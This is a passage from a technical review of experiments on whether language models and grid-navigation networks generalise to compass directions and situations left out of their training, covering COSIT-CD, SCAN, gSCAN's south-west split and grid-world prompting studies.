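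A better experiment would remove one heading-side pair at a time. There are 16 pairs, each with 360 questions. It could start with the questions in which someone heads north-west along a north-east shore or side. North-east would still occur as a side with people heading south-east, north-west would still occur as a heading, and all eight answers would remain. If the model then failed on the removed questions, that would be strong evidence for a brittle pattern, because only the combination would be new.

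If the model passed, the researcher could also remove the questions in which someone heads south-east along a north-east shore or side. North-east would then never appear as a side, although it would still appear as a heading. Finally, the researcher could remove every question with "north-east" in its text or answer. The model could still train on the other three two-part names, which appear in the remaining 840 intercardinal questions. The researcher should keep the number of training questions the same at every step. The step at which accuracy falls would then indicate whether the model needs to train on the pair, on north-east as a side, or just on the word itself.

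Each step would need to be repeated with several random seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports results for standard language tasks across five seeds. On the least stable task, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 4.3 percentage points (a variance of 18.22). Variation of that size could not explain a 60-point gap, but it could considerably change the 44 errors in Experiment 5.

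Differences can be much larger on questions unlike the training data. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small networks that differed only in their random seeds. The training text described geometric relations between cities, such as distances. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On test questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. On questions like the fine-tuning examples, median accuracy was 0.89, and networks that failed on mixed groups often did just as well as those that succeeded.

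Yang and Park also repeated the fine-tuning of seven of these networks with 14 seeds. The fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for networks that were close to generalising. Their networks are far smaller than Gemma and learned from artificial data, so the effect may differ in size for Gemma. Still, repeating Experiment 11 with more fine-tuning seeds would only show how reliably this one pretrained copy of Gemma fails. Andreakis and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B and two Qwen 3.5 models on their final dataset, which includes every direction, and all three reached 100%. Training those models with directions missing would take little compute and would test whether the failure is specific to Gemma.

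## What happens when the directions are familiar but the situation is new?

Seven of the eleven experiments by Andreakis and colleagues kept all eight directions in the training data and changed something else, such as the kind of place or the verb. The fine-tuned model generalised easily to new verbs and pronouns. Its performance on a new kind of place depended heavily on which other templates it had trained on.

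| Experiment | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T1 only | T2 to T6 | 58.73% |
| 3 | T1, T3 and T5 | T2, T4 and T6 | 61.01% |
| 4 | everything except T4 | T4 | 100% |
| 6 | 80% of the questions for each verb | the rest | 100% |
| 7 | 80% of the questions for each person form | the rest | 100% |
| 9 | everything except "unicycling" and "perambulating" | those two verbs | 100% |
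| 10 | everything except "She is" | "She is" | 100% |

### One rule for lakes and islands

In Experiment 2, the model trained only on T1, the plain lake question. It then answered 2,819 of 4,800 questions correctly (58.73%). It missed 61 of the 2,880 questions in T2 to T4 and every question in T5 and T6.

A single shortcut, finding the side and answering with its opposite, produces this pattern and would score 66.7% on the whole benchmark. It is right for every lake, park and road (T1 to T4) and wrong for every island (T5 and T6), where the sea lies on the same side as the shore. Every error is 180 degrees off, which matches the errors Andreakis and colleagues describe.

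They call this severe shortcut learning, which describes the errors well, but T1 did not require the model to learn anything else. None of its training questions mentioned an island or asked about something beyond an edge, so the model could not learn from them that "island" requires a different sign from "lake". The test therefore required more than new combinations of familiar parts. Gemma must have encountered many times in pretraining the fact that sea surrounds an island, but fine-tuning on lakes did not connect that fact to the task.

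The model may not even have learned to identify the side. In all six templates the side is the second direction in the question, so a model that always reversed the second direction would score the same. Rewording the question to put the shore before the heading would show which rule the model follows.

### What contrary examples change

Experiment 3 added the park (T3) and the island (T5) to the training data. The shortcut fails on the island questions, so the model had to learn when to reverse the side and when to repeat it. It scored 94.06% on T2 and 75.00% on T6, the island question with a turn, on which the earlier model had scored zero. But it scored only 13.96% on T4, close to chance.

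Andreakis and colleagues explain that the earlier model had solved T4 by accident. A model that always reverses the side can ignore the rest of the sentence, so an unfamiliar road doesn't affect its answer. Once the model has to choose between reversing and repeating the side, it needs a cue, and the cue it has learned may be missing or misleading in a T4 question.

This seems right but incomplete, because the training data included a useful cue. T3 uses the word "side" and always calls for the opposite direction, as does T4. A model that relied on "side" would have got T4 right, so this one probably relied on something else.

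Punctuation is one possible explanation for the T4 errors in Experiment 3. Cohn and Blackwell's 2024 wording has a semicolon before the final question in T1 and T3, a full stop in T4 and T5, and a comma in T2 and T6, an inconsistency they list among the benchmark's minor flaws. The rule "reverse after a semicolon, repeat after a full stop" fits every training question in the experiment and gives the wrong answer to every T4 question. This is a conjecture, and Andreakis and colleagues print T1 with a full stop, so their files may differ from the 2024 wording. Repeating the experiment with uniform punctuation would test it. Checking the size of the T4 errors would also help, since repeating the side gives an answer 180 degrees off, while giving the road's own direction is 90 degrees off.

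### Did the model combine what it had learned?

Experiment 4 left out only T4, and the model answered all 960 T4 questions correctly. Andreakis and colleagues call this "true compositional generalization". They argue that the model had learned from T3 how to handle "side of", so it could apply the same rule to a road and ignore the clause about which way the road runs.

T3 cannot be the whole explanation, because it was also in the training data for Experiment 3, where the model failed on T4. Experiment 4 added the templates T2 and T6. Both include a clause about turning round that does not affect the answer, so they gave the model practice in ignoring such clauses. They also put a comma before both lake and island questions, which would make punctuation a less useful cue. And they increased the training set from 2,880 questions to 4,800, so the model had more training overall.

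T4 is a weak test of composition. It has the same answer rule as T3 and also uses the phrase "side of". It adds only the word "road" and one clause, and the model can ignore both. Ignoring them is a useful kind of robustness, but it does not require the model to combine two learned operations.

COSIT-CD contains the ingredients for a better test:

| | Keeps going | Turns round |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | T1 | T2 |
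| Island | T5 | T6 |

A researcher could train a model on T1, T2 and T5 and test it on T6. The model would have seen people turning round and islands, but never together. If it had learned that turning round is irrelevant, it would score 100%. If it had learned to reverse the side whenever someone turns round, which is correct for every turn in training, it would score 0%.

None of the eleven experiments tested a new situation using only familiar directions. Experiment 3 left out T6, but it also left out T2, so the model had never seen anyone turn round. The model scored 75.00% on T6, exactly 720 out of 960, which is what it would get by solving 12 of the 16 heading-side pairs in all 60 wordings. The new clause may therefore have interfered with certain directions rather than certain verbs or pronouns.

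### Unfamiliar verbs and pronouns

The results for wording are much clearer. In Experiment 9, the model trained without the verbs "unicycling" and "perambulating", then correctly answered all 1,152 questions that used them. In Experiment 10, it trained without the 960 questions that begin "She is", then answered them all correctly. Experiments 6 and 7 were easier because the training data still included some questions with each verb and each pronoun.

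The model had evidently learned that these words do not matter. But, as in the controls, memorising the answers to the 96 spatial problems would also have been enough to score 100%, since each problem still appeared in the training data in at least 48 other wordings. This is why the 100% in Experiments 9 and 10 is compatible with the 33.33% in Experiment 11, which removed direction words. The answer depends on those words, whereas a model can skip an unfamiliar verb.

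### The Minimum Viable Dataset

Andreakis and colleagues turned their findings into four rules for what they call a Minimum Viable Dataset:

- **Complete spatial vocabulary:** include every direction the model will need.
- **Intentional lexical conflict:** include cases where the same word, such as "shore", calls for opposite answers.
- **Atomic composition:** show each rule and each modifier, such as turning round, separately.
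- **Semantic minimalism:** do not bother with variety in verbs, pronouns and other irrelevant words.

The third rule relies on Experiment 4 and so has little direct support.

They then built a training set from new material. Its basic questions follow the pattern of T1 and T5 but replace the lake and the island with 16 other pairings, such as the coastline of America and the ocean. Combining these pairings with ten verbs, six subjects and 16 heading-side pairs gives 15,360 questions. The version they carried forward uses subjects and verbs that do not come from COSIT-CD, such as "Linda", "the rover" and "sauntering".

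The model's score on COSIT-CD depended strongly on the instruction around the question. The model scored 33.56% when the usual instruction ("You are a helpful assistant...") was left out of training but included in the test, 63.25% when it was left out of both, and 81.16% when it was included in both. Later experiments always included the instruction and trained the model to predict only the answer.

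The researchers next looked at which templates still failed and added training questions to fix them.

| Training data | Accuracy on COSIT-CD | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns of T1 and T5 | 81.16% | T2, T3, T4 and T6, which averaged about 72% |
| Plus paraphrases of turning round | 83.33% | all of T3 |
| Plus paraphrases of T3 | 99.91% | five T4 questions |
| Plus paraphrases of the road clause in T4 | 100% | none |

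At the second stage, the model scored 100% on T4 without having trained on any road clauses. This supports the idea that practice with one kind of irrelevant clause helps with another.

Accuracy on T3 fell to exactly zero at the same stage. Andreakis and colleagues attribute this to the template's complicated syntax, such as "along the middle of" and "located in the centre of". But a confused model would probably get some answers right by luck, so a consistent wrong rule seems more likely. In most of their printed examples, a question about the inside repeats a place name already given ("the east border of San Marino. In which direction is San Marino?"), while a question about the outside names a new place ("In which direction is Italy?"). The model could learn to reverse the side when the target has already appeared and to repeat the side when the target is new. That rule works for every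 template except T3, where the bandstand is new but lies inside the park. Asking for the direction of the park instead of the bandstand would show whether the model used this rule.

To fix T3, the researchers wrote five paraphrases for each of three phrases. Using every combination would have produced 11.52 million questions and required about 208 days of training, so they sampled 107,520 and trained for about 47 hours.

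#### The five "unicycling" errors

The resulting model made five errors, all on one T4 problem with the verb "unicycling". In this problem, someone is unicycling south-east along the south-west side of a road that runs south-east to north-west. The road is to the north-east, but the model answered "north-west", the last direction in the question. The problem has six versions with "unicycling", one for each person form, and the model failed on five. It answered the other 571 "unicycling" questions correctly.

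These errors show that an irrelevant verb can change the answer, which was not apparent from the perfect scores in Experiment 9. Andreakis and colleagues go further and call the errors "empirical proof" that small models match surface patterns and do not map space. But five errors in one small part of the benchmark, from one training run, cannot support a general claim about small models. With another random seed, the errors might have appeared elsewhere or not at all.

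They also seem to conflict with the fourth rule, that variety in wording is unnecessary. The researchers removed nearly all the remaining errors by adding paraphrases. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that models fine-tuned with one fixed instruction template stuck to it, while models trained on varied prompts generalised well to new instructions. Varied wording seems useful wherever a model could learn to treat a constant phrase as a cue.

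### Is the final 100% evidence of generalisation?

The final score shows that a model with one billion weights can answer every COSIT-CD question correctly after training on other questions. Llama 3.2 1B and the two small Qwen 3.5 models also reached 100% with the same dataset, so the method does not depend on Gemma.

Results on COSIT-CD are weak evidence about new situations, because the researchers used the benchmark to decide what to add to the training data. After each failure, they wrote paraphrases of the part that had caused it and ran the same benchmark again. By the last stage, every template had close counterparts in the training data. Results from the three other models have the same problem, since those models were trained on a dataset that already fitted the benchmark.

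Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied how much such counterparts can raise a score. They define a semantic duplicate as a training item that differs in wording from a test item but teaches what is needed to solve it. They fine-tuned the Olmo 3 model on rewritten versions of half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both that half and the other half. It stayed at about 28% on a related set of detective puzzles, a pattern they call shallow generalisation.

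The puzzles were so hard for Olmo 3 that it scored near chance before and after training, so they could easily have missed a small benefit. There was also an exception to the pattern: training on rewritten versions of one set of programming problems raised accuracy on a different programming test from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on counterparts can therefore teach something more general, but a higher score on the original benchmark does not show that it did. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) described the same problem earlier, reporting that models trained on reworded test questions matched GPT-4 on three widely used benchmarks.

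The compass model's first-stage score of 81.16% is more informative than its final 100%. By then the model had trained only on patterns like T1 and T5, with different objects, verbs and travellers, but it still answered many questions from the other templates. A better final test would use situations that someone else wrote after the dataset was finished, such as a guard walking along the inside of a castle wall. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model already scores well above chance.

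### From templates to people's own words

All the compass questions come from templates, including the paraphrases in the new dataset. *From Templates to Natural Language* (Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) tests models on instructions written by people. In its task, a model reads instructions for arranging washers, nuts, screws and bridges on an eight-by-eight grid and writes Python code to build the arrangement. A simulator runs the code, and the answer counts as correct only if the whole board matches the target.

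They fine-tuned six models on template-generated instructions for 2,240 boards and tested them on template-generated and human instructions for the same target boards. Simple boards have no repeated objects, while regular boards repeat an object in a pattern. The table gives results for three of these models, two commercial models without fine-tuning, and a person who followed the human instructions.

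| | Template, simple | Template, regular | Human, simple | Human, regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fine-tuned | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Person | – | – | 0.98 | 0.76 |

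The fine-tuned models were almost perfect on templates and much worse on human instructions. The two smaller models in the table scored almost the same on templates, but their scores on human instructions for simple boards differed by 28 points. A near-perfect template score was therefore a poor predictor of how well a model would follow human instructions.

Template training still helped. Before it, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored only 0.14 on human instructions for simple boards and 0.23 for regular ones. The model followed the required format reliably both before and after training, so more than its formatting improved.

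Part of the remaining gap comes from the instructions. The person rebuilt only 76% of the regular boards, and Claude 4 Sonnet, which had not been trained on the templates, also dropped from 0.98 to 0.60. Kranti and colleagues found that human instructions for regular boards resembled the templates much less than those for simple boards did, which may explain why the fine-tuned models did worse on them. But regular boards also require different code, so wording is not the only difference. No one has run a comparable test of the compass model, although asking a few dozen people to describe a walk round a lake would be inexpensive.

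### Does training transfer to a different spatial task?

Andreakis and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on StepGame, a set of questions about chains of relations between objects, and tested it on COSIT-CD. They used only questions with one or two hops and compass directions. The model scored 9.01% when trained on the whole text and 14.43% when trained only on the answers. The better score is ten percentage points above the model's score before fine-tuning but barely above chance, so the model may have learned little more than to stop repeating directions from the question. Training on a table of combined compass relations produced lower scores, of 7.22% or less.

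Transfer in the other direction was no better. The eleven models fine-tuned on parts of COSIT-CD scored between 12.73% and 14.85% on StepGame, compared with 14.17% for the original model and 11.1% for random guessing. The required answer format cannot explain this result, because the scoring program compared the probabilities each model gave to the listed answers.

The researchers' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that small models cannot absorb general spatial concepts and apply them to physical settings. StepGame has no shores, islands or travellers, and COSIT-CD never requires a model to combine two directions, so each dataset leaves out much of what the other tests. The researchers also did not report a StepGame score for the model trained on the far more varied situations in the Minimum Viable Dataset.

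Fine-tuning on COSIT-CD lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 68.90% to between 50.13% and 61.24%. Andreakis and colleagues consider this acceptable for a robot that only has to navigate, but a robot that also has to understand other requests might perform worse.

Other studies have found some transfer. After training on the building templates, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B improved from 0.82 to 0.90 on TidyBot, which involves sorting household objects into containers, but only from 0.10 to 0.11 on colouring patterns in a hexagonal grid. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) reports broader gains for models that take images as well as text. Training them on generated questions about how a scene would change improved their results on six other benchmarks, but existing spatial training did not help them answer the generated questions.

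## Can a model move in a direction it has seen only in parts?

The compass model answers with a single word, but in an older group of tests, a neural network receives a command such as "walk to a blue square" and must produce every turn and step needed to carry it out. In the best-known of these tests, networks learned to reach targets to the south and targets to the west, but failed on every target to the south-west. Unlike Gemma, which is a pretrained language model, most of these networks were trained from scratch on the test's own data.

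### Held-out turns in SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. A network translates each command into a sequence of actions. SCAN has no map, so a word like "right" only changes the output:

- "walk right" means turn right, walk.
- "walk opposite right" means turn right, turn right, walk.
- "walk around right" means turn right and walk, four times over.

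Lake and Baroni's best network scored 99.8% when they split the commands randomly into training and test sets. They then trained networks that saw "turn left" only as a complete command, and tested them on longer commands containing it, such as "turn left twice". The best network scored 90.3%. When they did the same with "jump", the best score was 1.2%.

They attribute the gap to the rest of the training data. The left-turn action also occurs in the output for "walk left" and many other commands, so the network was trained on it often. The jump action occurred only in response to "jump". Even with "turn left", the network made odd errors. In a typical run, it handled "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

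In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) used SCAN for a test closer to the case of a direction missing from training. They trained a network on all the "left" commands but only some of the "right" ones. To succeed, it had to treat "right" like "left" with the turns reversed.

| Left out of training | Accuracy on what was left out |
|---|---|
| "jump around right" | 98.43% |
| "opposite right" with any verb | 47.62% |
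| "right" directly after any verb | 23.49% |
| "around right" with any verb | 2.46% |

The network easily extended "around right" from three verbs to a fourth, but it could not work out "around right" from "around left" and "walk right". One typical error was to replace one of the four right turns with a left turn.

A few examples greatly improved the network's accuracy. After training on 64 commands containing "look around right", it was about 70% accurate on "jump around right", and with about 1,100 it was almost perfect. Loula and colleagues take this gradual improvement as a sign that the network was learning about particular cases, since a network that had learned the general rule would not have needed the examples.

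Later methods did much better on SCAN. GECA, which creates extra training examples by swapping phrases that occur in similar contexts, scores 82% on the "around right" test, according to *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-3, a pretrained model, scored 16.7% on one of SCAN's compositional tests with a standard prompt and 99.7% with newer prompting methods.

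Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, seem to have difficulty learning the rules. *ALTA* (2024) describes a hand-written SCAN program that compiles into a small transformer, so the architecture can represent a solution. But the paper notes that no transformer had reliably learned SCAN without a symbolic breakdown of the task or extra data from a symbolic system.

### A grid with no targets to the south-west

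Each SCAN command always translates to the same actions. In gSCAN (grounded SCAN), Ruis and colleagues made the correct actions depend on a scene as well. An agent stands on a six-by-six grid with coloured circles, squares and cylinders of various sizes. The network receives the command and the grid, and produces a sequence from six actions: walk, push, pull, stay, turn left and turn right. An answer counts only if the whole sequence is correct.

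The training set has 367,933 examples. None has a target to the south-west of the agent, although targets lie in all seven other directions. The agent always starts facing east, and by convention it travels horizontally first and then vertically. These are the correct routes for plain walking commands:

| Target | Correct route |
|---|---|
| east | walk |
| west | turn left twice, walk |
| north | turn left, walk |
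| south | turn right, walk |
| north-east | walk, turn left, walk |
| south-east | walk, turn right, walk |
| north-west | turn left twice, walk, turn right, walk |
| *south-west (test only)* | *turn left twice, walk, turn left, walk* |

Suppose the command is "walk to a blue square", and the square is one cell west and one cell south of the agent, which starts facing east. The correct sequence is turn left, turn left, walk, turn left, walk. The first two turns leave the agent facing west, and the third leaves it facing south.

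This tests a held-out combination, because the network has to combine a distance west with a distance south. It also resembles a test of a held-out answer, because no plain walking command in training has a route of this form. It does not test a held-out word, because the command never mentions a direction.

Ruis and colleagues trained a network with separate components for reading the command, processing the grid and producing the actions. It scored 97.69% on the random split and 0% on the south-west split in all three runs. GECA, which had helped on SCAN, also scored 0%. In gSCAN, it changed the commands and objects but not the action sequences, so it could not create a south-west route.

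### Did the network know where to go?

The agent usually walked all the way west or all the way south and then failed to turn toward the target. It ended in the target's row or column 63.10% of the time.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, found the same pattern with a transformer. It scored over 99% on five of gSCAN's eight test sets, including 99.95% on the random split, but 0% on the south-west set. The agent finished in the right column 32.91% of the time and in the right row 45.30% of the time, but never in both. For a blue square one cell to the south-west, the transformer produced "turn right, walk", which moved the agent south but not west. The agent never reached the target by any route, so strict scoring does not explain the 0%.

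Both groups looked at the network's attention weights, which determine how much each grid cell contributes to the next action. The weights were highest on the correct cell, which suggests that the network had found the target but could not produce the route. This evidence is indirect, because a high weight on a cell does not show that the network has extracted the cell's position correctly.

Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, test this more directly by splitting the task among four separately trained networks. One finds the row and column of the agent and the target, and another plans a route from those numbers. The planning network doesn't have to interpret the grid, but the system still scored 0% on south-west. The network that finds the coordinates might also have failed on these grids, so giving the planning network the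 true coordinates would be a useful check.

The turn at the corner is one reason the route is hard to infer. A network has to turn left when going east then north, right when going east then south, and right when going west then north. Changing either east to west or north to south in the first route switches the turn to a right, but changing both switches it back to a left. A network that treats west and south as separate reasons to turn right will therefore wrongly turn right when going west then south.

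### What changes when the agent looks again?

*Recursive Decoding* (Setzler, Howland and Phillips, 2022) showed, with two changes to the test, that the missing turn is not the whole explanation. One was a version of the data in which the agent starts facing a random direction. Training then includes the actions that lead south-west from an east-facing start, because the same actions lead north-east from a west-facing start. It also includes examples in which an agent facing west turns left to go south.

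The other change was to update the grid after each action. The original network receives only the starting grid and produces the whole route from it. With recursive decoding, the network predicts one action, a program moves the agent, and the network receives the new grid before it predicts the next action. The table gives exact-match accuracy on south-west targets.

| | Agent always starts facing east | Agent starts facing a random direction |
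|---|---|---|
| Network sees only the starting grid | 0.00% | 0.28% |
| Network sees the grid after every action | 3.11% | 43.60% |

Neither random starting directions nor updating the grid helped much alone. With random starts alone, the turns were familiar but of little use, because the network still had to plan the whole route in advance. Updating the grid makes the second half of the route an ordinary problem, since after walking west the agent only has to reach a target due south. But if the agent always starts facing east, plain walking commands in training never have it facing west with a target due south. Random starts provide those examples, which probably explains why the two changes worked so well together.

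Setzler and colleagues also checked whether the network had simply benefited from seeing more varied grids. They added all the intermediate grids to the training data as separate examples but had the network plan the whole route as before, and it scored 0.29%.

The 43.60% also understates how often the agent reached the target, because exact match accepts only the standard route. On plain walking commands, the agent got there by some valid route 86.32% of the time, sometimes correcting a wrong step along the way.

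So the model originally failed mainly because it had to plan an unfamiliar route without feedback. A robot that looks around after every step doesn't have to do this, and would probably do much better than the 0% result. It would move south-west by solving a series of familiar problems, without planning the whole route.

### Recognising south-west and walking there

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether a network could recognise a direction it had seen only in parts. In about 260,000 new examples, the command describes the target by its position relative to another object, as in "a blue square north of a red circle". The grid also contains similar objects, so the network must use this relation to find the target.

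The training data left out two relations, "south west" and "north". For "south west", the network had to combine "south" and "west", which it had seen separately. For "north", it had to extract the meaning from "north east" and "north west". The tests restrict where the target lies relative to another object, but not which way the agent has to walk.

They tested their transformer with and without cross-modal attention, an important component that lets the processing of the command and the processing of the grid influence each other. The table also includes GroCoT, a modified transformer that encodes each cell's row and column more directly, from *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal, 2022).

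| Network | Random split | "North" left out | "South west" left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gSCAN network | 86.48% | 81.41% | 81.84% |
| Transformer with cross-modal attention | 94.66% | 59.29% | 49.50% |
| Transformer without cross-modal attention | 92.71% | 86.34% | 87.10% |
| GroCoT | 99.9% | 99.5% | 96.5% |

Cross-modal attention raised the score on the random split by two points but lowered the score on "south west" by almost 38 points. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the network with this component fitted certain details of the training data too closely. A researcher who chose between the two versions by their in-distribution scores would have picked the one much worse on new directions. Its score of 49.50% on "south west" may not reflect even partial understanding, because if a grid had just one similar object as a decoy, choosing between the two at random would be right half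 the time.

GroCoT, a transformer trained from scratch, scored 96.5% on recognising an unseen combination of directions. The same design scored 0% on walking south-west in a comparison by Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023), *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*. In the recognition test, the network must interpret a new combination in its input but then produces a familiar kind of route, whereas walking south-west requires a new combination in the output.

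This could also explain why the fine-tuned compass model did well when one answer was missing from training. It only had to produce a single word it already knew, not a new sequence.

However, the two grid tests also differ in their commands. The recognition commands contain the words "south west", while the walking commands leave the network to work out the direction from the grid. A fairer comparison would give the same trained network the same grids and ask it either to identify the object south-west of the agent or to walk to it.

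Results from ReaSCAN, a 2021 extension of gSCAN, do not contradict this account, because none of its special test sets leaves out a direction of travel. ReaSCAN's commands have longer descriptions, such as "the blue circle that is in the same row as the small green square". Sikarwar and colleagues found that GroCoT averaged 82.2% on the special test sets, and 99.9% when they added the number of the target's cell to the command. They conclude that finding the target is the main difficulty and that the models navigate very well, but the 99.9% only shows that the network can walk in directions it was trained on.

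ReaSCAN also illustrates how a test can require something the training data do not teach. GroCoT scored only 27.3% on commands that link a second description to the first with "that is" instead of "and". The two expressions had played the same role in training, so the network was not trained to treat them differently. When Sikarwar and colleagues changed the training data to make the difference clear, transformers could learn it.

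The south-west split is fairer than this, because the correct route follows from the geometry of the grid. But it assumes the network can learn from other routes how turning works.

### What did the remedies build in?

Researchers have tried many ways to improve gSCAN scores. Their results on south-west depend heavily on what knowledge they supplied by hand.

| Method | South-west score | Knowledge built in |
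|---|---|---|
| Compositional networks | 11.52% | grammatical structure of the command; synonyms and antonyms |
| Modular networks with extra data | 0.0% | division into four subtasks; rules for generating new adverbs |
| Recursive decoding | 3.11%, or 43.60% with random starts | a program that updates the grid after each action |
| Generated demonstrations | 3% | a procedure for creating examples, with no rules about directions |
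| Demonstrations from a hand-written program | 50% | rules for choosing useful commands, and their correct routes |
| GPT-3 with a logic program | 100% | a logic program that works out the actions |

Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding*, built a different network for each command by connecting small networks, one per word, according to the command's grammar. They also used a dictionary database to link opposites such as "small" and "large". Their score varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.18 points, and later papers quote a lower score of 5.73%.

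Grammar unsurprisingly helped little here, because "Walk to a blue square" has the same structure wherever the square is. The networks also receive an observation of the agent's surroundings at each step, which may account for some of the improvement.

Ruis and Lake's modular system did very well on what its extra data covered. They wrote a small rule language that generated 150 new adverbs describing ways of moving. Accuracy on "pull while spinning", a combination missing from training, rose from 19.04% to 76.84%. The system learned from the new data how to modify a route, but the data included nothing about routes to the south-west. For some adverbs, the planning network writes its route in compass directions, such as "North North West". A south-west route written this way would need only "West" and "South", with no turns to work out, but the system still scored zero on south-west routes.

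Spilsbury and colleagues trained three networks on gSCAN alone. Given a command and a grid, the first network generates similar commands and the second predicts their action sequences. The third receives 16 of these pairs as worked examples and predicts the action sequence for the original command.

This method worked well for "pull while spinning", scoring 80%, but it is weaker for a missing direction because the network that writes the action sequences has never learned to go south-west either. Only 24% of its examples for south-west targets were both possible to carry out and correct.

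Better examples helped, but the score rose only to 50% when a hand-written program supplied correct ones for the same object on the same grid. These examples could include the exact route the network needed, and Spilsbury and colleagues acknowledge that some might even have been test answers.

The system with the perfect score does not use its language model to navigate. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023), GPT-3 converts the command into a few logical facts, such as the colour and shape of the target, and a logic program then finds the actions. The system got all of the first 1,000 examples in each test set right. This is a sensible design for a practical robot, but the result does not show whether a network can learn to combine directions.

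A low average score can also hide differences between training runs. Spilsbury and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on gSCAN commands that GPT-3.5 had reworded to sound more natural. It averaged 8% on south-west, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Since scores cannot fall below zero, at least one run must have scored above 30%. Some networks may therefore find a partial solution by chance. The networks that Yang and Park trained on city geometry also varied from one random seed to another.

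### Pretrained models on gSCAN

Spilsbury and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3, a pretrained language model, on gSCAN. They converted each grid into text listing the coordinates of the agent and the objects. In some versions, the prompt also included worked examples, which they either retrieved from the training data or generated as before.

| Examples in the prompt | Random split | South-west |
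|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieved for a similar command and grid | 32% | 0% |
| Retrieved for a similar predicted route | 75% | 0% |
| Generated for the same grid | 73% | 17% |

The first row provides no evidence about directions, because the model had not learned the task at all. The third row is more informative because Llama 3 solved most ordinary gSCAN problems in this setting but none to the south-west. However, the method chose Llama 3's examples by comparing routes with another network's prediction, which would usually be wrong for a south-west target, so the examples may have led Llama 3 towards the wrong route.

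The pretrained model scored 17% on south-west with generated examples, and 27% when the commands were reworded. Pretraining may have contributed to these scores. The network that Spilsbury and colleagues trained from scratch scored 3%, but its training and examples also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

These results also come from an old model. GPT-5.4's score of 99% on Snorkel AI's text-based grid test suggests that current frontier models can follow routes in every direction, although that test does not withhold any direction from training. To test whether pretraining solves the gSCAN problem, a researcher could fine-tune a recent model on the seven training directions until it scored nearly 100% on them, then test it on south-west without any examples in the prompt. Running the test both with a fixed starting grid and with a new grid after each action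 would distinguish the ability to plan a new route from the ability to find the next step.

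## Can a model place a direction from examples in its prompt?

A researcher can also withhold a direction without training the model. The prompt contains a few solved problems that use only some of the directions, followed by a problem whose answer is one of the others. The model has to work out the missing direction from the examples and what it learned in pretraining. In 2022, GPT-3 showed some signs of being able to do this, although the size of the effect depends on how one scores partly right answers. In 2026, a model with one billion weights failed a similar test almost completely.

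### Grids with a single 1

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, investigated whether a model that has only read about directions can connect the words to positions in a small world. They made each world out of text, as a grid of zeros with a single 1. The position of the 1 determines the direction, so the answer for this grid is north-east:

```
0 0 1
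0 0 0
0 0 0
```

They generated 672 grids with up to eight rows and eight columns. In their main test, the prompt shows labelled grids from one part of the compass, such as north, east and north-east. The model must then label grids from another part, such as south, west and south-west. They repeated this for the other parts of the compass and averaged the results.

The prompt never mentions south, but the model's training data certainly included the fact that south is the opposite of north. If the model can connect that fact to the examples, it can infer that a 1 in the bottom row means south.

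### What do rotated and random worlds rule out?

A model might score well on these grids only because it has learned from the many maps and matrices in web text that things at the bottom go with the word "south". Patel and Pavlick therefore repeated the test with the labels moved. In a rotated world, every label moves round the compass by the same angle (90, 180 or 270 degrees). In a random world, the labels are shuffled. The table gives an example of each.

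| Position of the 1 | True world | Rotated by 90° clockwise | A random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | north | west | south-east |
| top right | north-east | north-west | south |
| right | east | north | north |
| bottom right | south-east | north-east | east |
| bottom | south | east | west |
| bottom left | south-west | south-east | north-west |
| left | west | south | north-east |
| top left | north-west | south-west | south-west |

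In this rotated world, the prompt shows "north" on the right, "east" at the bottom and "north-east" at the bottom right. A model that has learned how the directions relate to each other can infer that "south" is on the left, while one that has memorised where each word usually goes will call the left "west". Patel and Pavlick compare this to being lost in the woods. If someone points east and tells you it is north, you will conclude that south is to the west.

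In the random world, knowing where "north" and "east" are doesn't help locate "south". A model that relies on the relations between directions should therefore fail.

The random world also provides a check on guessing by elimination. A model could rule out the three labels that the prompt has already used for other positions and guess one of the remaining five. This requires no geometry and would be right 20% of the time in all three kinds of world, so rotation alone could not reveal it.

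These are the scores on directions missing from the prompt:

| Model | True world | Rotated worlds | Random worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
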